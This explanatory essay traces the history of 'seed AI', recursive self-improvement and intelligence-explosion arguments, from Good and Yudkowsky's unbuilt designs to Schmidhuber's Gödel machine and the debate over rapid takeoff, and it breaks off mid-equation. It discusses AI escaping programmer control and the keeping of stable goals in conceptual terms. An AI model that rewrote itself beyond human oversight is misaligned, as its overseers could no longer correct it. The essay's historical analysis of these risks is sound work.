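# Seed AI and deep learning: what early theorists expected of self-rewriting programs and how AI actually advanced

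## What was a "seed AI"?

A seed AI is a hypothetical program that understands its own design well enough to improve it, and uses each improvement to find the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term as a teenager in the late 1990s. For several years he and a small circle around him thought building a seed AI was the best route to machines smarter than people.

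AI then advanced by a different route. Companies now train large neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data, and nobody, including the engineers who trained them, can tell how a network works just by inspecting it. But the older idea remains relevant because these networks now write much of the software used to build their successors. People still argue about whether the seed AI theorists were simply wrong or foresaw something that arrived in a different form.

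*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the standard definition of a seed AI, which is an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the paper in their 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Self-understanding means that the program has some grasp of what its parts are for, and self-modification means that it can change them. "Recursive" adds the demanding requirement that the changed program be better at making changes. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes it run faster. A compiler may make thousands of improvements to a program, but none of them makes the compiler better at finding improvements, so it stops once it has run through its fixed routines.

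In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence", which here means the ability to reason about almost any subject. The programmers had to supply some of that ability first. A common retelling gets this starting point wrong. In the wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, a seed AI begins with "minimal intelligence" and evolves over many iterations to human level and beyond, with no human help.

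His reason was that a program must already have some intelligence to make itself more intelligent. A program with little intelligence can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including its own code. Early on, it could only tune minor components against targets set by the programmers, who would do nearly all the work. In a mailing-list post from the same year, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for benevolent.

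The retelling has some basis in his earlier writing. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called for a seed AI "initially dumber than human" that would redesign itself to become smarter. But a mind can be dumber than human and still be far from minimal, and by 2002 he was describing the starting point as a crude but complete mind, with all the necessary parts already working together. He conceded that a process with no intelligence at all could in theory produce intelligence, since evolution had, but he didn't see how anyone could give such a system human morals. In September 2021, an editor flagged the wiki entry for updating because it still described Yudkowsky's institute as trying to build a seed AI, according to the edit history of the copy on a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* page.

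### Weak and strong self-improvement

Many things improve in a way that makes further improvement easier. To explain why a seed AI would be different, Yudkowsky split any such process into an improver and the stock of content it works on.

Yudkowsky called human evolution and human culture weakly self-improving, because in each a process that stays the same improves a growing stock of content. In evolution, natural selection acts on a pool of genes. Adaptations for intelligence and language opened the way to further adaptations, so development sped up, but natural selection itself did not get any better at producing them. In culture, the human brain adds to a stock of knowledge. Learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next, so knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but the brain has hardly changed in the past fifty thousand years.

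In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the improver. If an AI finds a better way to reason about programs and builds it into itself, it can use that ability to look for the next gain. Yudkowsky held that no known natural process works like this. He concluded only that the exponential growth of culture is a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Progress might be slower than exponential at first, because the improver starts out very weak, and might be faster than exponential later, as the improver gets stronger. The case for a rapid takeoff relies on the later speedup, but the possibility of a slow start is part of the same argument.

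Goertzel had distinguished a brain like ours, in which the low-level learning machinery stays fixed while knowledge and habits of thought change, from one that could alter the properties of its own neurons and one that could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the first was weak self-improvement, or learning, and the other two were strong, so on this view a mind can learn a vast amount and still be only weakly self-improving.

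### From Good's machine to the Singularity Institute

The British statistician I. J. Good made the underlying argument more than thirty years earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

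That argument does not require a program to edit its own code, and Good did not imagine such a program. He assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a huge artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel. It would learn from experience through reward and punishment, and an instructor would teach it much as one teaches a child. Its builders would find the right settings through theory, experiment and successive approximation. He also expected it to be expensive, estimating that simulating a whole human brain and body might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

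On his personal website, Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. Good's actual claim was broader, covering a machine that designs a separate successor as well as a program that edits itself. His 1965 guess about the kind of machine involved was closer to what happened than the seed AI documents were.

Those documents began to appear in September 1998. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished design for a self-enhancing program and listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among several alternative titles. He said the philosopher Max More had provoked it by disputing that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI. The following year, in *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term and defined it more plainly than he later would: an AI that understands its own source code (the instructions that programmers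 write) and can rewrite the code and its architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology.

A second version of the design came out in May 2000. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The Foresight Institute, an organization devoted mainly to nanotechnology, ran a notice titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which included his one-line description of seed AI as AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

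Two months later, on 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013, and it no longer tries to build one. A longer design document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", followed in 2001, and the *Levels of Organization* paper in 2002. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which is a good reason to take the definition from the 2002 paper, but the earlier documents remain the best evidence of what people expected at the time.

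### What "its own source code" means for a modern system

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The assistant looks at the calendar, writes to the dentist's office, reads the reply and enters the new time. These steps depend on several quite different things.

The first is the scaffold, a layer of ordinary software that programmers wrote and can read. It passes the request and some written instructions to a neural network, gives the network access to the calendar and the email account, carries out the steps the network chooses, and reports what happened.

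The network selects each word of the email to the dentist by doing arithmetic on its weights, often many billions of numbers. No programmer wrote a rule about dentists or polite ways to reschedule.

The weights came from training. Months earlier, engineers at the company that makes the assistant ran a fairly short program, the training code, which set up the network's structure and then repeatedly adjusted its weights to improve its performance on a huge body of data. Training and the assistant's daily work both use compute, meaning calculation on large numbers of specialized chips, and training a leading model takes a great deal of it.

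These distinctions hardly arise in the program Yudkowsky described in 1999. The instructions its programmers wrote are its mind, so when it edits them, it edits its own thinking. For the dentist assistant, "its own source code" could refer to three things, and rewriting each has a different effect.

The assistant could rewrite its scaffold today, since the scaffold is ordinary code. For example, it might add a better way to check for clashing appointments. This looks like weak self-improvement, because the network that thought of the change would stay as capable as before. Arguably, though, the scaffold is part of the improver, and an assistant with better tools is better at building tools. Experiments would be needed to find out how far that loop can run.

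Rewriting the training code would not change the assistant now handling the appointment, only the next network, and only after somebody had paid for another training run. This is closer to Good's machine designing a better machine than to a program operating on itself. It could still be strong self-improvement if the new network were better at designing networks.

The remaining part is the weights, which hold the assistant's information about appointments. In one sense they are the real program, and some people compare them to compiled code, the machine-readable form of software that humans rarely read directly, though others dispute the comparison. Nobody wrote the weights, and they lack the names and comments that help a programmer follow ordinary code. Training changes them constantly but by a fixed procedure, which counts as learning under the test Yudkowsky applied in his reply to Goertzel.

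### What the theorists expected

The documents of 1998 to 2002, together with some later statements by Yudkowsky, contain eight expectations that one can check against the record.

1. People would design the architecture by hand. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original coding and design, and he dismissed the hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

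2. The AI would understand itself. *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a mailing-list post, names an understanding of program architectures as the main requirement for a program that is to rewrite itself.

3. Code rewriting would be the engine of progress. Programmers would dominate at the start, and past some point most gains would come from the AI's changes to its own source code and architecture.

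4. Modest hardware would do. This did not mean a desktop computer, since the *Plan* allowed for renting a supercomputer for the final stage. But in a later debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he had in mind. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, takes this to imply a very small amount of computing power.

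5. A small team could build it. The *Plan* has the institute starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen staff, with a whole open-source industry around them to share the work. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had largely given up on the industry and was relying on a private research team.

6. The takeoff would be sudden. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes, in which one small gain might set off a long chain of others, and he saw no grounds for expecting AI to linger near the human level.

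7. The AI's goals would stay stable while it rewrote itself, because its designers would have built them to. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as a problem of design. *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), a post about the stages of the project, sets a deadline for solving it: the structure of Friendliness had to be complete before the AI moved into machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself.

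8. It would arrive between about 2005 and 2020. Garfinkel quotes this range from a 2001 statement, which gives 2008 or 2010 as the likeliest dates. The statement calls the estimate a guess and makes it depend heavily on funding. The *Plan* had set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, but that was a deadline for beating nanotechnological weapons, and Yudkowsky noted that it was not the most likely date.

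## How was a seed AI supposed to be built?

Yudkowsky set out his fullest engineering plan for a seed AI in *The Plan to Singularity*. He announced it on 1 January 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, but its stages match those in the announcement's table of contents, which begin with a new programming language and end with "Transcendence".

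He worked backwards from the seed AI, which he had designed, at least in outline, by 1998. Early on 28 April 1999, he thought he saw how to build it. He expected a better programming language to make possible a compiler that could optimize its own code, and that compiler to lead to the Singularity, his word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He warned readers that, by his standards, the exciting part did not begin until the ninth of the fourteen stages.

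### Why it would take an industry

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project to build on a realistic budget. He rejected the idea that simple principles would be enough if backed by a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. The hardware approach is close to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton later defended as the "bitter lesson". Yudkowsky thought earlier researchers had believed in such approaches because the field's founders worked on small projects with very weak computers, and so took up theories of thinking that promised success on that scale.

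He therefore planned for volunteers to write the core as open-source software, which anyone may read and change, and for companies to build products on top of it. The early versions would have to be useful enough to sell long before they were intelligent. He chose programming as the first market, partly because information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. A tool that could understand code would also be a step towards an AI that could improve its own code.

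His model was Eurisko, a program by the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI, and pointed to its results in game-playing and chip design. He thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages, though he would have to do it without the program's source code, which was not available.

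### Flare, Aicore and the codic cortex

The plan was to develop two lines of software, a programming language called Flare and a framework for building AI programs called Aicore, and eventually merge them.

In most languages a program is plain text, so software that analyzes it must first work out its structure. The Singularity Institute (2001) proposed that Flare should store programs and their data as XML, a format that puts a labelled tag around every item. Ideally, Flare would store the state of a running program the same way. Adding a tag to an XML item doesn't break the rest, so a programmer or an AI could attach a note to a few lines of code explaining their purpose, and other software could use the note. The institute called Flare an "annotative" language. Flare appealed to the project mainly because an AI written in it could inspect and alter its own source code without its makers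 having to become experts in compilers.

XML is clumsy to read and write, and some people on the mailing list disliked the choice. Yudkowsky answered in July 2001 that he wanted XML for its underlying tree of labelled items. The angle brackets would matter only when someone saved a program to disk or looked at its internals. Programmers would normally write in a more conventional notation called FlareSpeak.

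Aicore was the more ambitious half. It would supply general reasoning once, so that an application programmer only had to describe a subject in a "domdule", short for domain module. A domdule had to let the AI represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts related to goals, and invent something that met a goal. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a domdule for analyzing a company's cash flow. This might include data structures that mirror payments and balances, small routines that flag a late payment, links between late payments and their causes, and the ability to work out a payment schedule that keeps the company solvent. Skills were supposed to carry over between subjects, so an AI that already knew how to look for anomalies elsewhere would be able to look for them in cash flow after a little experience.

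The most important domdule was the one for source code, which would give the AI a "codic cortex", a built-in sense for programs. People have a visual cortex, a region of the brain specialized for sight, but no equivalent for code, and Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. He expected this domdule to reach the market first as an intelligent debugger.

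The first release, Aicore One or "Chrystalyn", would have lacked nearly everything that defines a seed AI, including the ability to alter its own design or learn a new subject independently. Programmers would have written its routines, each with a meaning that a person could read directly. Yudkowsky called this kind of AI "crystalline", and much of the later work consisted of replacing crystalline parts with ones the AI could learn or change.

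### From the compiler to Elisson

In the middle stages, progress on Flare would help Aicore and vice versa. The second full version of the language would have AI built into it. Standard software libraries would become domdules, so the AI could use them without a programmer spelling out each call, and could spot a programmer's silly mistakes in using them. The second version of Aicore would come with a "Planetary AI Pool", where AIs around the world would share the rules and concepts they had found. Yudkowsky worried that the pool might yield all its easy gains in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards.

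He also wanted "scalable software", meaning programs that get steadily better when someone gives them better hardware. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue. By his account, IBM's researchers simply kept adding computing power until it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This conflicts somewhat with his dismissal of simple principles and a lot of hardware, and his fallback plan relied on hardware even more. If nanotechnology arrived first and brought vastly faster computers, he proposed to run a cruder "brute force" seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. He left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but thought it worth a try. So he accepted that hardware could replace insight to some extent, but he didn't want to rely on it.

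The ninth stage was the self-optimizing compiler, which he credited to Dan Clemmensen, another writer on the Singularity. The AI would now have domdules for Flare and for other programming languages. It could translate old programs into Flare, and turn Flare into machine code (the raw instructions a processor carries out) that ran as fast as a conventional program. It could also turn machine code back into readable source, with names and comments. The AI could then understand all of its own software and start to optimize itself.

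Yudkowsky mostly didn't expect a takeoff at that point, though many people would. He thought a compiler of this kind would produce a superbly optimized version of the existing design, perhaps with some new tricks, but not a new kind of design. He thought the same of Aicore Three, the release in which domdules would learn to connect themselves to one another and the AI would improve much of its own code. He called such circular improvement necessary but not sufficient, because the AI would still need a spark of creativity. He still wanted Aicore Three to have a nearly complete and safe system of goals as a precaution.

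After Aicore Three, Flare and Aicore might merge, and most everyday programming would be done by telling an AI in ordinary language what one wanted. Yudkowsky included this stage mainly in case journalists asked about it. He wasn't sure that it would happen or that it would be a good thing, and the project didn't need it. But he thought there was "no way" it could come before the self-optimizing compiler, because the programs would run too slowly. People now do a great deal of programming this way without having first built the compiler.

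The last piece of software was Elisson, the seed AI. Its builders would explain every aspect of it in a form it could understand and manipulate, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design. They would also give it the goal of thinking better, which Yudkowsky defined as getting better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. He argued that since one could in theory find any innovation by searching all possible designs, a self-modifying mind that understood such searches should be able to innovate in practice. Much of his argument depends on that step, but there are so many possible designs that the whole difficulty is searching them cleverly. The *Plan* contains little about how Elisson would do this, though Yudkowsky did call Elisson the deepest research project humanity would ever face.

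He thought the institute's own computers might be enough for the final run. If not, the institute might quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no existing machine was powerful enough, the team would continue its research and try again when a better one became available.

### Dates, staff and money

Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses. He hoped to release a first, partial version of Flare within six months to a year. He expected Chrystalyn to do something impressive after two or three years and to have a substantial number of users after four years at the earliest. He admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". But if the project could start a gold rush in AI within four years, he thought six more would be enough for everything else, which gave the target date of 2010.

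Yudkowsky planned to start with two full-time programmers, one working on Flare and himself on Aicore. He estimated that this would take about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so the project could survive for three years. With around $10 million, the institute could hire proper development teams. With between $100 million and $1 billion, he thought it should definitely reach the Singularity, and might do so before anyone fought a war with nanotechnology. The couple of dozen staff he foresaw could probably reach it too, but only with unlimited time.

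Once the institute existed, Yudkowsky put a notice at the top of the *Plan* saying that much of it had already become obsolete. When he switched from an open-source industry to a private team, he also cut the technical timeline to three stages, because he now understood the problem better and believed it might take fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case he was wrong.

### Three billiard balls

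Yudkowsky's August 2001 post *Milestones for GISAI*, named after the design document "General Intelligence and Seed AI", described what the private team would have to do. It is the most concrete account of what building a mind by hand would have involved.

The programmers would first get each part of the mind to work in isolation, then get all the parts to work together to produce a single thought. This first thought would be "choreographed", meaning that the programmers would decide in advance what the AI was going to think, set up the machinery to think it, and fix whatever went wrong as the thought ran. The machinery had to be general, so they could not write special code for that one thought.

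Next the AI would need concepts, which Yudkowsky called symbols. The programmers would write his example, "three billiard balls", by hand. One way was to have the AI recall an example of three balls and match it, ball for ball, against whatever was in front of it. Once that worked, they would try "three sets of four billiard balls", and then write a symbol for "number".

The programmers would then delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and see whether the AI could form it again, first with the programmers arranging the steps, and later without help, in a simulated world where the idea was obvious and useful. The AI would next have to generalize from three billiard balls to three of anything, and eventually to the idea of number. Yudkowsky expected this last step to be extremely difficult.

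The team would work on thoughts at the same time. Early thoughts would be fixed templates with a few blanks that the AI could fill with different symbols. With enough templates, it could form simple plans or descriptions, roughly at the level of "See Spot run". Later it would combine symbols without templates, as freely as people combine words into sentences. It would also have to learn to deliberate. Something in its mental picture of a situation would trigger a thought, the thought would change the picture, and the changed picture would trigger the next thought.

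Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn to play tic-tac-toe somewhere in the middle of this process. Towards the end it would show serious intelligence and some creativity. Up to this point it would depend on routines that people had written in Flare, although its own thoughts would gradually take over some of their work. Then, in a step Yudkowsky called the drop into machine code, it would rewrite itself in code of its own making. After that, people would do more teaching than programming as they brought the AI's design skill up to human level.

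In this scheme the programmers had to design machinery that could produce concepts, rather than fill the AI with knowledge by hand. They would put in a concept to test the machinery, then take it out to see whether the machinery could produce concepts on its own. There was a lot of machinery to design. Yudkowsky mentioned that he had left out memory, the senses and the ability to tell facts from imagination and goals, along with "whole bunches of stuff". Much of that had to exist before the first milestone.

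### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, came to the same idea from mathematics. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. A version of the paper appeared in the same collection as Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization*.

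A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share one computer. The first is an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, which interacts with the outside world. The second is a proof searcher, which reasons from axioms, or statements it can assume without proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs of various events, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own starting code. A program can contain a complete description of itself, as programmers have shown by writing programs that print their own text.

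The designers also supply a utility function, a formula for how well things are going from the machine's point of view. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present moment t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the state of the machine and its environment.

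Schmidhuber imagines an agent at eight in the evening with nothing in the fridge. The shops close at half past eight. Suppose its present program does not include a trip to the supermarket. The proof searcher goes through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof, and one of the rewrites makes the agent leave for the shop immediately. The machine adopts a rewrite only when it has proved a statement of this form:

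u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep the old program and go on searching)

Finding and checking the proof takes time, so the statement refers to a moment t₁ slightly in the future. If the machine finishes its check before t₁, it waits until t₁ and then hands control to the new program. The new program can change anything, including the proof searcher. In the supermarket case it would probably change very little, and the agent could work out the details of the route on the way.

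Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite adopted under this rule is "globally optimal". The proof depends on the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of keeping the old program. Keeping it means continuing to search, so that value already includes every better rewrite the search might find later. If waiting for one of those were the better choice, a machine with consistent axioms could not prove that it should switch now. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the first must be worthwhile with all its consequences counted. It also covers changes to the utility function, which must be improvements by the standard of the old one, so the design is a natural starting point for work on goal preservation.

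The theorem's claim of optimality covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, so it does not imply that the machine will become the best possible program, or even a good one. With weak axioms, the machine might never prove anything useful and would then keep its original program forever.

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, partly because its search for proofs is so slow. The proof searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time according to a probability set in advance. In a language with K instructions, a program of l instructions might have a probability of 1/Kˡ. Schmidhuber showed that the search will find a proof within a constant multiple of the time the right program would need by itself, but the constant is roughly Kˡ. If the language has 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the constant is about 10²⁰.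 A proof that the right program could produce in one second might take the searcher around three trillion years. A Gödel machine can in principle speed up its own searcher, which earlier universal search methods could not do, but it has to find the first such improvement with the slow searcher.

Better theorem proving would help with that problem, but the machine also needs true axioms from which useful conclusions follow. The designers may leave the environment mostly unknown, for example by assuming only that some computer program generates it. But the fewer possibilities the axioms rule out, the harder it is to prove that any particular change will help. Gödel also showed that a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will be unable to make some changes that would have helped.

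Schmidhuber replied to this last point that people are no better off, since without a proof that a change is useful "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in trials, without proof that they will keep working. A Gödel machine could also use trial results, since it can treat its observations as theorems and reason about probabilities, but it would still have to prove that the results justified the change. The builders of later self-rewriting agents dropped this requirement and relied on testing.

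The Gödel machine also does not fit well with Yudkowsky's view of what a seed AI needed. Schmidhuber called his design "conceptually very simple". It has no codic cortex and no hand-built concepts, and its only understanding of itself is a set of axioms about its own code. It relies on a few simple principles and would need an enormous amount of hardware, a combination the *Plan* had ruled out.

### What anyone actually built

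Flare got further than anything else in the *Plan*. In April 2001 Yudkowsky was still telling would-be volunteers that work could not start until at least one person could run it full-time. The project launched that July under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001). The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) opened with a foreword headed "Earth needs Flare" and promised to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.

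At the time there was no code, and the Singularity Institute hoped the team would write the first line in late August. It also thought the AI project would probably begin before Flare was ready, in which case the programmers would have to imitate Flare in Python, an existing language. The Flare Project's home page later listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, but still described a "current proposed design". No usable version of the language ever appeared, and SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001), the project's entry on a site where programmers share open-source code, shows no releases.

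Aicore and Elisson never got beyond design documents. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the *Plan* that his ideas were at an early stage, calling Chrystalyn "simply an idea" and accusing himself of "aggravated vaporware" for discussing Flare before he had finished designing it. Schmidhuber ended his paper with an open practical question about which generally useful theorems designers should give a Gödel machine at the start, so that it doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

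Some self-modifying programs had already run by then, on a smaller scale. Schmidhuber classed Lenat's as human-assisted rather than autonomous. In the 1990s he and his colleagues had built learners that could change the way they changed themselves. An algorithm periodically checked whether rewards had come faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this test. These learners used no proofs and solved a task that was complex by the standards of the time.

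## Why was code rewriting expected to lead to a rapid takeoff?

Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky most admired, changed some of its own rules of thumb, got slightly better at changing them, and then stopped improving. An optimizing compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but only once. Anyone who expected a seed AI to take off had to explain why it would keep improving when these programs had stopped.

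Yudkowsky developed his explanation between 1998 and 2013. It depends on five claims:

1. An AI can change whatever does its thinking, which people cannot do.
2. A smarter AI finds better changes.
3. Past some level of intelligence, each gain leads to another that is at least as large.
4. The AI can make these changes quickly, mostly on computers it already has or can easily get.
5. Nothing in particular holds AI back at the human level.

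Critics mostly doubted that the gains from self-rewriting would stay large, or that they would let one AI outpace the rest of the world. They rarely denied that a smarter AI would find better changes.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to work out when self-improvement would stall and when it would continue. He described a seed AI by its intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power.

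An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its code uses that power. A smarter AI is better at optimizing its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore smarter still. Computing power hardly changes from month to month until faster chips come out or the AI becomes smart enough to design them, so in the short run the AI's progress depends on how much intelligence and efficiency improve each other.

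He wrote the crucial slope as de/di, the extra efficiency (e) that an AI gains from a little extra intelligence (i). When this slope is close to zero, a smarter AI finds little more to fix and gets stuck at a bottleneck. It might get through by working more slowly, for example by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, but that might not be enough if the problem lay deep in its design.

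Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the point beyond which each gain in intelligence produces enough efficiency to bring about another gain at least as large, or one large enough to keep the reaction going. He expected the AI to reach it by coming to understand its own architecture, which would let it design new abilities rather than only refine the ones it had. He took Eurisko, which had never been able to program new subject areas for itself, as a precedent for getting stuck just short of that point. He also guessed that this would be the last bottleneck, but attached "no great force" to the idea.

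Although Yudkowsky put great weight on design, he admitted that raw computing power might affect the outcome as much as all the details of architecture, and that nobody knew how much a seed AI would need. If human programmers did a worse job than evolution, a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Such an AI would take off easily once it started improving itself, because every improvement to its wasteful code would free a great deal of hardware. If the programmers did a better job than evolution, the AI might match a person with a tenth of the brain's computing power. It could then stay at the human level for years, until faster computers became available. He thought this delay could last ten years at most.

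His best guess was that the AI would hit a bottleneck, and then its intelligence would rise sharply. The rise would start somewhere below human intelligence, pass it quickly, and stop only when the AI could develop something like nanotechnology.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI's first improvement adds 10 units of intelligence, and each gain leads to another k times as large. With k = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k).

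| k | Total after ten rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | no limit |

A small difference in k eventually has an enormous effect, but it is hard to see early on. The first two gains are 10 and 9 units when k is 0.9, and 10 and 11 when k is 1.1. Ordinary measurement error could hide the difference.

Estimating k requires knowing how much efficiency an AI gains from extra intelligence, and how much intelligence it gains from extra efficiency. If 10 more units of intelligence let an AI make its code 4% more efficient, and that 4% adds 9 units of intelligence, then k is 0.9. Nobody in 1998 could measure either gain, because no program could improve itself in this way.

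One would also need to know whether k stays the same. It would tend to fall as the AI used up the easy improvements, though a major insight could raise it again. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a simple example of a ceiling. If a program already runs at 25% of the best possible efficiency, it can double its efficiency only twice, however clever its programmer is. This limits how much faster a program can do a fixed task, but it is less of a limit on an AI that gives itself new abilities, and Yudkowsky's argument relied on such abilities.

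Finally, k doesn't measure how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, people have plenty of time to react when a round takes a year, but not when it takes an hour.

### Would AI stop at the human level?

Max More, whose doubts had provoked Yudkowsky's first design, accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI, but not that it would then jump straight to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps minds of every kind get stuck near that level.

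Yudkowsky had two replies. One was that an AI with every human ability would not really be at the human level, because it would also have a computer's abilities. He imagined a combination of Kasparov and Deep Blue that could wonder how to get a queen onto a certain square, then examine a million moves in a fraction of a second to find out. An AI with a codic cortex would have a similar advantage in programming.

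The other reply was that human intelligence is poor evidence about where self-improvement stops, because people don't improve themselves in the relevant sense. Genes direct the wiring of the brain, and becoming smarter doesn't improve that process. Even so, he said several times during the argument that More could be right.

By 2002, Yudkowsky had taken a firmer position. He argued in *Levels of Organization* that humans are just the first species to become smart enough for rapid cultural growth, so our level is more likely to be a minimum for that kind of growth than a limit on minds. AI would stall at human level only if every way of improving it ran out at the same point, which he thought was too much of a coincidence. He considered hardware progress alone enough to make a stall unlikely. Over about five million years, evolution gave our ancestors a roughly sixfold increase in prefrontal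 cortex relative to other primates. At the time of the paper, computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, so it grew sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power at once.

I think this is a good argument that an AI would not stop for long at exactly the human level, but it doesn't establish how fast the AI would improve. An AI could move through the human range slowly without ever stopping.

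### Ladders and dominoes

The 2002 paper also uses two metaphors for an AI improving itself. In the first, the AI is climbing a ladder. From each rung it can see a certain number of possible improvements. Once it has made them all, it can climb to the next rung only if it has become smart enough to see new ones.

Yudkowsky described four stages in an AI's ability to improve itself. In the first, the AI applies a few rigid routines, as a compiler does. In the second, it can search for improvements, but needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains. In the third, it can always see many possible improvements, but only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds. In the fourth, the AI's own changes sometimes make it smart enough to see new kinds. He left out the stage at which the AI no longer needs the programmers, and remarked that AI researchers generally treated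 that subject as taboo.

The other image is a row of dominoes. Examining one domino isn't enough to predict how many will fall, because that depends on how the rest are arranged. In the worked example, the first gain is always 10 units, but the total could be 20 units or unlimited.

This makes the argument hard to test in advance. Years of small, disappointing gains could mean that the process will never take off or that it hasn't yet reached the necessary threshold. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would go afterwards.

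### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson had suggested that the world economy might one day double in between a month and a year. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might advance far ahead of everyone else.

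Yudkowsky began with his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He acknowledged that the process making the improvements had changed slightly on rare occasions, such as when sexual reproduction evolved, but he argued that an AI that understood its own design would be the first improver with no fixed part.

He compared the difference to reinvesting interest. Someone who puts $100 into a bond at 10% a year and spends the interest receives $300 over 30 years and still has the original $100. Someone who reinvests the interest ends up with about $1,745. In the first case income is constant, and in the second it grows with the size of the investment:

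dy/dt = m·y, so y grows like eᵐᵗ

Here y is the amount invested, t is time and m is the rate of interest. Humans already reinvest their knowledge in this way, but a seed AI would also reinvest in the intelligence that produces the returns. Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

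The keyhole looks wider if one tries some other equations. Suppose that an AI's rate of improvement is its current ability raised to some power p:

dy/dt = yᵖ

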